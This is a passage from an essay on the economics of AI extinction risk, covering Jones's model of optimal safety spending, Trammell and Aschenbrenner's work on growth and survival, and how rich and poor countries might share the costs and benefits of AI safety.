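Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of runs. It was zero in 33% of runs, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. With risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

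The averages depend on the ranges that Jones chose, so they aren't evidence about how well safety spending works. There are no past data on how much a billion dollars of spending reduces extinction risk from AI. The finding that substantial spending is usually worthwhile is more robust than any of the percentages, and Jones kept it in the version published as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*. He also compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%, but concedes that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

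One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview reported by Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount to spend on safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", though he couldn't give an exact figure.

None of this requires concern for future generations or foreigners. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about government policy, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only people alive today, already justifies much more spending on reducing catastrophic risks than now. They put an American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

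### Why richer people buy more safety

At γ = 2, a life-year is worth 6 years of consumption to someone who consumes $40,000 a year and 13 to someone who consumes $80,000. The first would give up about 6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing that year, and the second about 13%. Under log utility, the value rises only from 6 to 6.7. The idea that safety is a luxury therefore depends on utility having a ceiling, as do the low risk cutoffs of rich countries.

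*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses diminishing marginal utility in a theory of long-run survival. In its model, better technology raises both potential consumption and the yearly chance of catastrophe, and a planner can lower that chance by giving up some consumption. While people are poor, the planner accepts the danger. Once they are rich, an extra dollar matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the yearly risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this path to the Kuznets curve, in which some harm, such as pollution, first rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

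Survival is possible in the model because safety measures outpace the danger. If people kept their consumption fixed and put all further growth into safety, the yearly risk would fall steadily towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume this relationship, but it is open to question because it would fail if no amount of money could make some technology safe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded in the 2024 version of their paper that people who care about long-term survival should usually want faster technological development, since it shortens the dangerous period. In the newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say more cautiously that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may well be high, and that below this rate there is no trade-off between consumption and survival. Growth could still be too fast.

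Their result also has limited bearing on the AI cutoff. It applies best to dangers that last as long as a technology exists, such as the ability to engineer viruses, because faster progress shortens the time people are exposed. The AI gamble here is a one-off risk from deployment. For such risks, the 2024 version finds that speeding everything up can leave the total risk unchanged, because the same experiment just happens sooner.

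### Who should pay for safety, and who benefits

Poorer countries would buy much less safety for themselves. In Jones's model, spending anything at all is worthwhile only if

share of the risk removed by a year's GDP × years of spending × willingness to pay

is more than 1, where willingness to pay is the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's income. For the United States the result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If people on $8,000 valued a life-year at 0.4 years of consumption, as the AI formula implies at γ = 2, it would be about 0.2, and they should spend nothing. With the value from the Kenyan and Ghanaian survey it would be between 2 and 2.7, so they should spend something.

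Rich countries don't have to settle which value is right, because they can pay for safety that protects Kenyans as well as Americans. Suppose the rich group in the example world spends 1% of its consumption on safety for ten years, which is $400 a person and $400 billion a year. At γ = 2, this lowers each rich person's utility by 0.083 units. The spending would be worthwhile for them alone if it cut extinction risk by 0.024 percentage points, or about one chance in 4,000. For the planner, who also counts the 7 billion others it protects, a cut of one chance in 30,000 is enough. Raising the same money from the poorer group would reduce utility by about 25 times as much.

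Because marginal utility falls with income, rich countries lose little welfare by paying for safety, and poor countries keep the benefit of growth. The planner would accept a one-year delay only if it cut the risk by a percentage point, but would accept ten years of safety spending if it cut the risk by about 0.003. If spending can reduce the risk at all, it makes sense to spend a great deal on safety before giving up growth in poor countries.

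This may not happen, though. Each rich country would prefer the others to pay, since it gets the protection either way. AI companies face a similar problem, which Jones described to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma: a company that slows down alone may only fall behind its competitors. He suggests a tax on AI chips to fund safety research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

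Safety spending can also hurt poor countries if it leads a rich government to deploy an AI it would otherwise have refused. Suppose the AI has a 6% extinction risk and the government's cutoff is 4.9%, as it is at γ = 2. Safety work lowers the risk to 4%, and the government goes ahead. If poorer countries get none of the growth, their people now face a 4% chance of death that they would otherwise have avoided, and they gain nothing. The planner, whose cutoff in this case is 0.9%, would have preferred no deployment. With the 5% sharing rule described above, the planner's cutoff would be 10%, and the same safety spending would leave people in both groups better off. Jones assumes that AI will arrive whatever happens, and in that case every reduction in risk helps everyone.
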